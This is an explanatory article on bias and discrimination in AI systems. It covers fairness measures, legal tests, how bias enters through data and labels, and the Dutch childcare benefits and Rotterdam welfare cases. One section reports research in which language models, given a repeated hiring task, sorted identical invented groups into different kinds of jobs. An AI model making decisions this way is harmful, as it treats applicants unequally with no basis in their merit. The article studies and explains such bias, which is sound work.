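# Bias and discrimination in AI systems, and de-biasing datasets as a remedy

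## Bias, discrimination and how they are measured

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. It is most concerning when the system makes or influences decisions about individuals, such as which job applicants a recruiter sees, which welfare claims an inspector reviews, which patients get extra care, or whose face a camera matches to a police photograph. Most such systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from recorded examples instead of following rules written by a person. If the examples reflect past discrimination or leave some people out, the program can repeat those faults on a large scale.

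One family of remedies, dataset de-biasing, changes the training data (the examples from which a model learns) by weighting, relabelling, adding, removing or rewriting examples, so that the model treats groups more fairly. Judging whether this works requires measuring fairness, and the several ways of doing so often give conflicting results.

### From records to decisions

A predictive model learns from labelled examples. A bank's file on a past borrower might hold income, debts and payment history, along with a label of "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model then produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the outcome Y occurs for a person with known characteristics v, written P(Y = 1 | V = v)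 in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018). A separate rule turns the score into a decision. The bank picks a threshold c and lends to everyone who scores c or higher.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring vendor, pymetrics, that worked this way. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model using the game results of at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. It labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored below "do not recommend". The model therefore learned to identify people who played like the employees the client had chosen, whether or not those employees were good at the job.

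Lowering the threshold lets through more people who deserve to pass and more who don't, so the choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Mitchell and colleagues explain that, for certain ways of counting that harm, a single threshold for everyone gives the best total result. This holds only if the scores are close to the true probabilities and the same mistake does equal harm to whoever it affects. For example, refusing someone a loan for a degree would have to count the same as refusing someone else a loan for a holiday.

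### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, meaning that the model's predictions miss the truth in a consistent direction. In newspapers, the word more often means that one group gets worse results than another. Lawyers are concerned with unlawful discrimination, which is a breach of a particular statute. The three can occur together or separately.

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. An accurate tool will therefore pick out many more women for follow-up. This result is unequal, but it involves no statistical error and is not unlawful.

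Mistakes can also be more common for one group than another without any fault in the estimate. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they exclude everyone whose stride is longer than a cut-off. A given stride implies the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman, so the tool has no statistical bias between the sexes. Yet in Long's figures it wrongly excludes 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go (20%) and 40 of the 80 such men (50%). The rate is higher for men because more of them have long strides and fewer are short enough to go.

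Acting on a sound statistical estimate can be illegal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* that an employer broke the law by making women pay more than men into its pension fund. Women live longer than men on average, but the Court held that the employer could not charge an individual woman more for being a woman.

A result can be accurate and still be unjust. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from "societal bias", where the data are correct but the world they record is objectionable. Even perfect crime statistics would depend on which acts a society has chosen to criminalize.

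### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of unlawful discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic (a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination). For example, an employer commits disparate treatment by setting a screening tool to deduct points from women.

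Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disadvantages one group more than others. A minimum height for warehouse staff, for example, applies to everyone but excludes more women than men. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the person suing must show that a particular selection procedure causes the unequal effect. The burden then shifts to the employer to prove that the procedure is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) frames the basic question as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination.

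European law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Disparate impact matters so much for AI because a model can have unequal effects even when developers leave race or sex out of its inputs. Leaving them out is easy and removes the most obvious form of disparate treatment, but other inputs may act as proxies, or stand-ins, for them, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

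### Six measures from one table

In this invented example, 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B apply for a job, and a model recommends some of them. We also assume that we know which applicants could do the job, although in practice nobody does.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Could do the job, recommended (true positives, TP) | 48 | 36 |
| Could do the job, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 12 | 14 |
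| Could not do the job, recommended (false positives, FP) | 12 | 9 |
| Could not do the job, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 28 | 41 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome, is 60% in Group A and 50% in Group B. The last column below gives the complaint a member of the worse-off group could make if the measure differed between the groups.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Complaint |
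|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all | 60% | 45% | The model recommends fewer of us. |
| Impact ratio | selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 0.75 | For every four of them who get through, only three of us do. |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 12/40 = 30% | 9/50 = 18% | Their unsuitable applicants slip through more easily than ours. |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 12/60 = 20% | 14/50 = 28% | Those of us who could do the job lose out more often. |
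| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 12/60 = 20% | 9/45 = 20% | Employers have more reason to doubt a recommendation when it goes to one of us. |
| False positive share | FP / all | 12% | 9% | Undeserved recommendations go to more of their group than of ours. |

Group B has grounds for every complaint except the one about the false discovery rate. The employer may see no problem, because four out of five recommended people in each group can do the job. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly argues that different measures serve different interests, since a qualified applicant cares most about the chance of getting the job, while a firm cares most about the chance that the person it hires is qualified.

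Whether a high selection rate helps or harms a group depends on what its members are selected for. If the same numbers described benefit claims, "could do the job" would become "committed fraud", and "recommended" would become "flagged for investigation". Group A would then have the grievance, because inspectors would investigate 30% of its honest claimants, compared with 18% of Group B's. Of every 100 members of Group A, 12 would face a groundless inquiry, compared with 9 in Group B.

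Each measure becomes a standard of fairness when it is required to be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and here Group B's rate is 15 percentage points lower. Parity in false negative rates requires the system to miss deserving people equally often in each group, and here the gap is 8 points. Ionescu and colleagues prefer this standard for much of medicine, where a missed case can be fatal and illness may really be more common in one group. The case for demographic parity is stronger when the recorded outcomes are themselves suspect. If one group's performance reviews are unfairly low, they distort any error rate computed from them, but they don't affect the selection rate, which is computed without them.

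When base rates differ, no threshold can satisfy all these standards at once unless the model predicts perfectly. This conflict was central to the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores arrested people from 1 to 10 on their risk of rearrest, for judges deciding on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and counted 5 and above as high risk. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) had received a high-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The makers replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race. Both were right about the numbers, and the base rates did differ, with 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants rearrested overall.

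Long sides with calibration. To equalise the false positive rates, judges would have to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same estimated risk. Long also imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would then require black defendants to meet a higher risk threshold than white defendants to get the money, which seems unfair. Mitchell and colleagues are less willing to choose one measure over the other. They observe that the false positive rate reflects the perspective of the innocent defendant, who wants the same chance of release as any other innocent person, while measures that start from the score reflect the perspective of the decision-maker.

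Long's argument against equalising false positive rates for their own sake seems right. It is weaker against using the rate as a warning sign, since a gap of 21 points shows who is harmed by the mistakes and gives a reason to ask why the base rates differ. In Broward County the answer is partly unknown, because COMPAS predicts arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, both the error rates and the calibration figures are inaccurate.

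### The four-fifths rule

In real hiring, nobody finds out whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. Two of the four kinds of outcome in the invented table would therefore be missing, and the false positive and false negative rates could not be calculated. Calculating selection rates requires only the number of people who applied and the number who got through, and the main American test uses these rates.

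The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines issued by the EEOC (1978) and other agencies. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Group B's impact ratio of 0.75 is below this 0.8 threshold.

A gap that size could be luck, so Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. Let a and b be the two selection rates, m and n the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups pooled together. The test statistic is:

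z = (a − b) / √[p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)]

In the example, p is 105/200, or 0.525, and z = 0.15 / 0.0706 = 2.12, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If the two groups had equal chances, a gap large enough to pass that cut-off in either direction would occur about one time in twenty. Group B therefore suffers adverse impact. With only 20 applicants in each group and the same rates, 12 selected against 9, the ratio is still 0.75 but z drops to 0.95, and chance remains a reasonable explanation. With 10,000 in each group and rates of 60% and 57%, z is 4.3, far above what chance would plausibly produce, but the ratio of 0.95 easily passes the ratio test.

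The guidelines leave more room for judgement than this two-part test. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of candidates. Under the guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact is discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually with evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. In 2026 the EEOC moved to rescind the guidelines, but the underlying statute remains in force.

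Measured bias can depend on which jobs and which groups of people are counted together. Bommasani and colleagues found that pymetrics passed the four-fifths rule when they pooled all its applications but failed it for some individual jobs, which is the level at which the guidelines apply. Mitchell and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's study of lawsuits that black women lost. The women could not prove sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, because black men had not. A table with one row for women and another for black applicants can likewise hide discrimination against black women.

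### Allocative and representational harm

The measures described so far concern allocative harm, which occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a treatment, or imposes a burden, such as an investigation. Allocative harm usually happens at an identifiable moment and leaves records that an auditor can count.

Representational harm occurs when a system depicts people in a way that demeans them, stereotypes them or leaves them out. It differs from harm that denies people something, such as a job or a loan. The researcher Kate Crawford brought this distinction to a wide audience in a 2017 lecture. An image generator causes representational harm if it draws every engineer as a man and every cleaner as a woman. Mitchell and colleagues cite an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned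 women more often than any other group. Such errors misrepresent these women even if they lose no job or loan as a result.

This harm is harder to measure, because there may be no correct answer to compare with and no list of people selected and rejected. Researchers can count how many of the engineers in a thousand generated pictures are women, but they then have to decide whether that number should match the present share of women among engineers, be half, or be something else. The two kinds of harm also overlap. If a language model has learned to associate engineers with men, and a company uses it to sort engineering applications, the stereotype can keep a woman from getting an interview.

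## How bias enters an AI system

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine two engineers who seem to have the same problem. One is building a smile detector that misses more smiles on women than on men because it was trained on too few pictures of women. She adds pictures of women until there are as many women as men, and the detector improves. The other wants to predict which job candidates are suitable, using human assessors' ratings of past candidates. His model rarely picks women, so he also collects more examples of women, but this doesn't help because the problem is in the ratings, and the new examples are rated the same way.

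The phrase "biased data" describes both files, but Suresh and Guttag consider it too broad to help anyone find a solution. They sort the sources of harm by the step where each arises, from the state of the world before anyone collects data to the way people use the finished system. Their 2019 account has six sources. A later version adds a seventh, according to *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022). The step matters because changing the dataset corrects only some of these faults.

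### The world and the sample

In 2018 women made up 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in that proportion would have been accurate, but it could still have reinforced the idea that the job belongs to men. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias, which closely matches what Mitchell and colleagues call "societal bias". Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women, and a developer could similarly add pictures of female executives to a training set. Changing the dataset in this way changes what the system shows, but not how many women run companies.

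Representation bias enters when developers choose whom or what to sample. Data collected through a smartphone app will miss many older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan than in those from North America or Western Europe. The high error rates of face-analysis programs on darker-skinned women are a better-known example.

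A model can serve a small group badly even when its training sample is proportional to the population. If a group is 5% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain about 50 of its members, so the model will have far fewer examples to learn from for that group than for everyone else. Collecting more examples from the group works well against this kind of bias, as the smile detector shows, as long as the new examples are labeled correctly.

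### Labels that stand in for something else

Developers often have no record of the thing they want to predict, so they use a stand-in. COMPAS, for example, predicts arrests instead of crimes. A hospital may want to know how much pain a patient is in, but its files record the painkillers a doctor prescribed. Measurement bias arises when the stand-in follows the real target less closely for one group than for another. If doctors take some patients' pain less seriously, a model trained on prescriptions will underestimate their pain. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, relays a complaint from Ochigame and colleagues that researchers often describe models built on arrest, conviction and incarceration records as predicting crime itself.

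The label a model learns to predict is often somebody's past decision, used as a stand-in for what the developers want to measure. A label of "hired" records what a manager did, which may differ from what the applicant deserved. Pymetrics's positive examples were also based on past decisions, and Amsterdam's welfare model depended on labels that were partly subjective. Ordinary testing won't expose prejudice in such labels. If the managers were prejudiced, a model that copied them perfectly would score 100% for accuracy, because the test labels would come from the same managers.

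Changing the dataset can correct this fault if the change is to the labels or the weight each one carries, but it is hard to know what to change. Suppose a set of medical scans shows less disease in one group than in another. Fewer people in that group may be ill, they may have been scanned at an earlier stage, when the disease is harder to see, or the people labelling the scans may have missed more of their cases. Jones and Glocker (2025) point out in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing explanations can fit the same data equally well, and that each may require a different remedy. Anyone who corrects a dataset therefore relies on assumptions about how it came about, whether or not they state them.

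### Why deleting the protected characteristic is not enough

An obvious precaution is to delete race or sex from the data. To see its effect, suppose 100 people from Group A and 100 from Group B applied for a job, all equally qualified. The managers hired 60 from Group A and 30 from Group B. They ignored where applicants lived, but most of Group A lived in the north of the city and most of Group B in the south.

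| | Group A applicants | Group B applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 48 + 6 = 54 | 54% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 12 + 24 = 36 | 36% |

A developer deletes the group column and trains a model on postcode alone. The model gives every northern applicant a score of 0.54 and every southern applicant 0.36. If the next 200 applicants have the same addresses, and the employer recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, it will recommend 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B, an impact ratio of 0.25. The managers whose decisions trained the model had a ratio of 0.50, so using the model produces a more unequal result than they did, even though group was not an input.

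Deleting the column did have some effect. With the column in place, the scores would have been 0.60 and 0.30, and the employer would have recommended all of Group A and none of Group B. The general relationship, which Jones and Glocker use in their own analysis, is:

P(Y = 1 | x) = Σₐ P(Y = 1 | x, a) × P(a | x)

Here x stands for the remaining features and a for the group. The score is an average of the groups' separate hiring rates, weighted by how likely each group is given the remaining features. For a northern applicant it is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.54. Suppose there is a second clue, such as the applicant's school, that is as informative as the postcode and independent of it within each group. When both clues point to Group A, the odds that the applicant belongs to it rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and the score rises to 0.58. When both point to Group B, the score falls to 0.32. With enough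 clues, the scores approach 0.60 and 0.30, the same as if the group had not been deleted from the data.

Some real data contain many clues to which group a person belongs to. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' sex, age and race from medical images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The classifiers predicted sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of at least 0.98 and race with an AUC of about 0.94 or 0.95. They were much worse at predicting sex from photographs of the retina, with an AUC of 0.64.

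The researchers then deliberately mislabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy in the training data, and tested the resulting models on correct labels. Where the groups were hard to tell apart (AUC below 0.9), accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The model had to treat both groups alike, so the other group's correct labels mostly outweighed the false ones. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more, mainly for the mislabelled group. A proxy is most harmful when combined with bad labels, because it lets the model learn a separate, worse rule for the mislabelled group.

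Deleting the proxies too is difficult, as *The long road to fairer algorithms* explains. This 2020 article by Kusner and Loftus appears in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A parole model might drop ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which can itself reflect racial bias in policing. Most data are biased in some such way, so the researcher must either discard nearly everything or keep biased features. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) examines language models' bias on anonymised résumés, which pose the same difficulty because subtle sociocultural markers remain.

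Deleting or rewriting features in a dataset can weaken a proxy, but it also removes whatever legitimate information the features held. Correcting the labels is better where possible. If the managers in the example had hired 45% of each group, northern and southern applicants would both have scored 0.45, and the postcode would have been harmless.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted spending

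One of the best-documented cases of a faulty label comes from American health care in the 2010s. Hospitals and insurers used commercial algorithms to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gave people with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assessed roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The study did not name the product or its developer (Scientific American, *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*).

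The algorithm took in a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This choice seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more and the programmes existed partly to save money. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

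The algorithm treated black and white patients alike when judged by spending, but not when judged by illness. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure among black patients than among white patients with the same scores.

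The score is distorted because black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to a clinic, time off work or childcare, and poverty makes all of these harder to get. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that some black patients trust the health system less and that doctors perceive them differently. Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 to a patient's annual bill, and that black patients' bills are $2,000 lower at every level of illness. A black patient with four conditions would then cost the same as a white patient with three, and an accurate predictor of spending would rank them equally.

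To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the two groups at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This overstates what a better model could achieve, because the simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, information no algorithm would have in advance.

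As a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's own data to train new models in the same way, again without race, but on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The second model was worse at identifying expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Its label may also be imperfect, because a condition enters the records only after the patient has seen a doctor.

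Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias in the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Becker's Hospital Review reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 more chronic conditions among black patients. According to HealthExec, retraining the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

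The successful repair changed the dataset by replacing the column the model was learning to predict, while keeping the same patients. Adding more patients of the same kind would not have removed the bias. It would have made the measurement of the $1,801 gap more precise, and the model would have reproduced that gap more faithfully. Checking the algorithm against its own label would not have revealed the problem either. The researchers saw it only because they also had the patients' medical records.

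### Fitting, testing and using the model

A dataset with good labels and enough people from every group can still produce a poor model if the model applies one rule to groups that differ. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias and give medicine as an example, because the same illness can appear and progress differently in men and women. For instance, if a blood marker signalled disease above 10 in men and above 6 in women, a model with a single cut-off of 8 would miss ill women between 6 and 8 and wrongly flag healthy men between 8 and 10. Giving women's records more weight would only lower the cut-off, so the model would catch more ill women but flag more healthy men. The remedy is to record each patient's sex and use a model flexible enough to learn two cut-offs, so deleting sex from the data because it is a protected characteristic would cause the harm.

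Learning bias, the source that Suresh and Guttag added later, arises when modelling choices increase differences in performance. A developer who maximises average accuracy, for example, has little reason to notice a group that makes up 5% of the data, because a model that is wrong about all of them could still be 95% accurate. Reweighting the data can counter this, although changing the training objective is more direct. Evaluation bias arises when the test data have the same gaps as the training data, or when the measure of success doesn't suit the intended use. Better test data will reveal a fault in the model but won't correct it.

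Other problems appear only once a system is in use. Data from Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. Retraining on examples from the new setting can fix that. Deployment bias comes from how people use the output, and the training data have little effect on it. For example, a judge may interpret a risk score in a way its designers never expected. *ECHO* (2025) describes a common pattern in which an organisation lets a tool meant to assist people make decisions on its own.

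### Bias that forms after training

In all these cases, something was wrong with the data, the model or the way people used it. Bias can also develop from a decision-maker's own early choices, even when the groups are identical and nobody starts with a prejudice. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* (Bai, Griffiths and Fiske, 2025) demonstrated this in people. In the main experiment, 1,310 participants recommended workers for 20 kinds of job in an imaginary city with four invented groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. Participants earned a point for each hire who succeeded, and learned nothing about the applicants they turned down. Every applicant had the same 90% chance of success in every job.

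A participant who saw a member of one group, the Rekus, succeed as a custodian tended to choose Rekus for similar jobs, so never discovered that the other groups would have done just as well. Participants sorted the groups into different kinds of work and came to see some as more competent or trustworthy than others. Those who only watched the mayor hire at random saw the groups as more alike.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, gave the same task to language models. Each run had 40 hiring decisions, and the researchers did 30 runs for each model and style of prompt. They sorted the jobs into four classes, typified by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors, and measured how far each group ended up concentrated in particular classes:

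stratification index = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of a group's hires in job class j. A group spread evenly over the four classes has H = 2, so the index is 0 if every group is spread this way. If each group works in only one class, the index is 2.

| Who made the decisions | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
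| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did, although such models usually do better on standard bias tests, which consist of isolated questions. Separating the groups did not improve hiring results, because every applicant had the same chance of success. Any pattern of hiring would produce about 36 successes in 40, so an employer who looked only at how many hires succeeded would see no sign of a problem.

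Wu and colleagues argue that the models learned these preferences during the task, because the groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next. The evidence for this is weaker for Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered directly. Its assignments varied least between runs, and it favoured certain pairings even when the researchers asked about one job at a time, before it had any experience to learn from. Wu and colleagues compare its index on that check, 0.234, with the random figure of 0.25. But the random figure comes from runs of 40 decisions, and the check pooled 400, for which chance alone would give only about 0.02. Some of this model's high score may therefore come from associations it already had with the invented names or their order in the prompt.

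Asking the models to be fair helped less than rewarding them for hiring from a variety of groups. The most effective remedy added a bonus of 1/(1 + n) points to each hire, where n was the number of people from that group already hired for that class of job. The bonus brought every model except Google's Gemini below the random baseline. But in another test, where the groups really were suited to different jobs, it reduced the number of successful hires.

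The experiment also gave the models almost no information beyond the group's name, whereas real applicants have a work history. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, so the hiring figures would probably be lower with full applications.

Correcting the original training data would not prevent a preference that forms during the task, because there is no biased example to remove. Further training on examples of even-handed exploration might change the habit, but Wu and colleagues tested only changes to the prompt, the settings and the task. If an employer keeps the record of who was hired for what and trains its next model on it, the accidental preference would become an ordinary historical bias in that dataset's labels, and correcting the data would be relevant again.

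## How biased systems harm people and society

A biased score usually harms someone only when an official, an employer or an automatic rule acts on it. The severity of the harm depends largely on what that action is and whether the person affected can challenge it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority runs a benefit that helps parents pay for childcare. About 583,000 households receive it, according to a 2020 investigation by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority. In 2013 the tax authority adopted a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model adjusted itself as it processed cases, and how its designers included nationality directly, rather than through a proxy, with the input "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Applicants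 who weren't Dutch therefore received higher risk scores.

The model estimated the chance of a mistake, but officials treated many of the people it selected as suspected fraudsters. They suspended the benefit and asked for more evidence, often without telling parents what was missing. Officials also couldn't see why an application had received a high score. A missing signature, or a late payment of the parent's share of the fees, could lead to a demand for a large sum, due immediately and in full. The tax authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to collect money even when an accusation was wrong. Amnesty International describes families who fell into debt, lost their homes or broke up.

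The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch cabinet in 2021. Later that year the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million for using personal data unlawfully (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the tax authority had also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In 2018 the tax authority still held nationality data on 1.4 million people that it should have deleted in 2014.

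The government defines a victim by how officials behaved. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the minister in charge of compensation, lists five signs that officials were prejudiced against a parent, such as stopping the benefit without looking at the individual case or cutting it over the slightest irregularity. None of the five involves a risk score, so the number of recognised victims doesn't show how many people the model wrongly flagged.

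Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that 69,577 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2025, and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each victim is entitled to at least €30,000. The formula for damages includes 25% of the amount the parent lost and €500 for every half-year the trouble lasted. The average award was €40,418, and 1,864 parents were awarded more than €90,000. The government told parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) reported that the state had also taken over or cancelled €887 million of debts, most of them owed by victims.

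The count of victims is disputed. The newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government had accepted that these parents never received a letter warning them that their benefit would stop, although its own records showed that many had. The minister replied that the records prove only that a standard letter was sent, and that a parent may qualify on other grounds. This objection is reasonable, but the ministry has refused to reassess the files, so nobody knows the true figure. The government's first check also wrongly turned away 14,805 parents whom a fuller review later recognised as victims.

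Compensating parents has been slow. Courts have given the compensation office a deadline for a decision 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. More than 20,000 parents have claimed for further damage. The foundation that handles many of these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

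The harm also reached people who had never applied for anything. In 2021 the government expected about 95,000 children of victims to qualify for payments of €2,000 to €10,000 each (NL Times, *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation*). Some families lost custody of their children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) interviewed one family whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from foster care. It also reported that a promised review of all such removals would not go ahead for now. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. Three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

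Removing nationality from the model would probably have spread the investigations more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents. But it wouldn't have helped a Dutch parent with a missing signature, who faced the same demand for repayment.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam used a model, developed with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank people on welfare by their risk of fraud. Journalists obtained the model from the city, which also accidentally sent them the training data. Global Voices' *If on welfare, better learn Dutch and be a man* summarises their findings. The inputs included age, sex, marital status, language skills, the length of the person's last relationship and a caseworker's opinion of how well the person could influence others. A woman in her twenties or thirties who had children and spoke several languages would rank as risky, and more so if her caseworker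 thought she was shy.

The model only ranked people. Officials investigated those with high scores, who could lose their benefits. These people did not know that they had been ranked or why. The city admitted to the newsroom investigating the model that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

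Experts judged the model to be only slightly better than random selection. Suppose that 100 random checks find 10 problems, and 100 checks chosen by the model find 12. Either way, investigators will question about 90 people who have done nothing wrong. Random selection spreads those people across everyone on welfare. The model finds two more problems, but most of the people it wrongly selects are young mothers and people with poor Dutch.

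### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of known people. The software scores each face in the database for similarity and returns those above a threshold. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone the software returns is an innocent person who looks like the culprit.

Large databases make false matches likely. Suppose a database holds a million strangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the software is worse at telling members of one group apart, and each stranger's chance is five in a million, the chance of at least one false match in a database of a million people from that group is more than 99%.

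Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured such differences in the software that police use to search the Police National Database. Its results, published in December 2025, showed that at one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The rate was 9.9% for black women and 0.4% for black men. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had known of the problem and raised the threshold for a match in 2024. This reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. The chiefs soon lowered the threshold again because forces complained of losing leads.

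Most facial recognition algorithms have shown some bias in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the top-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

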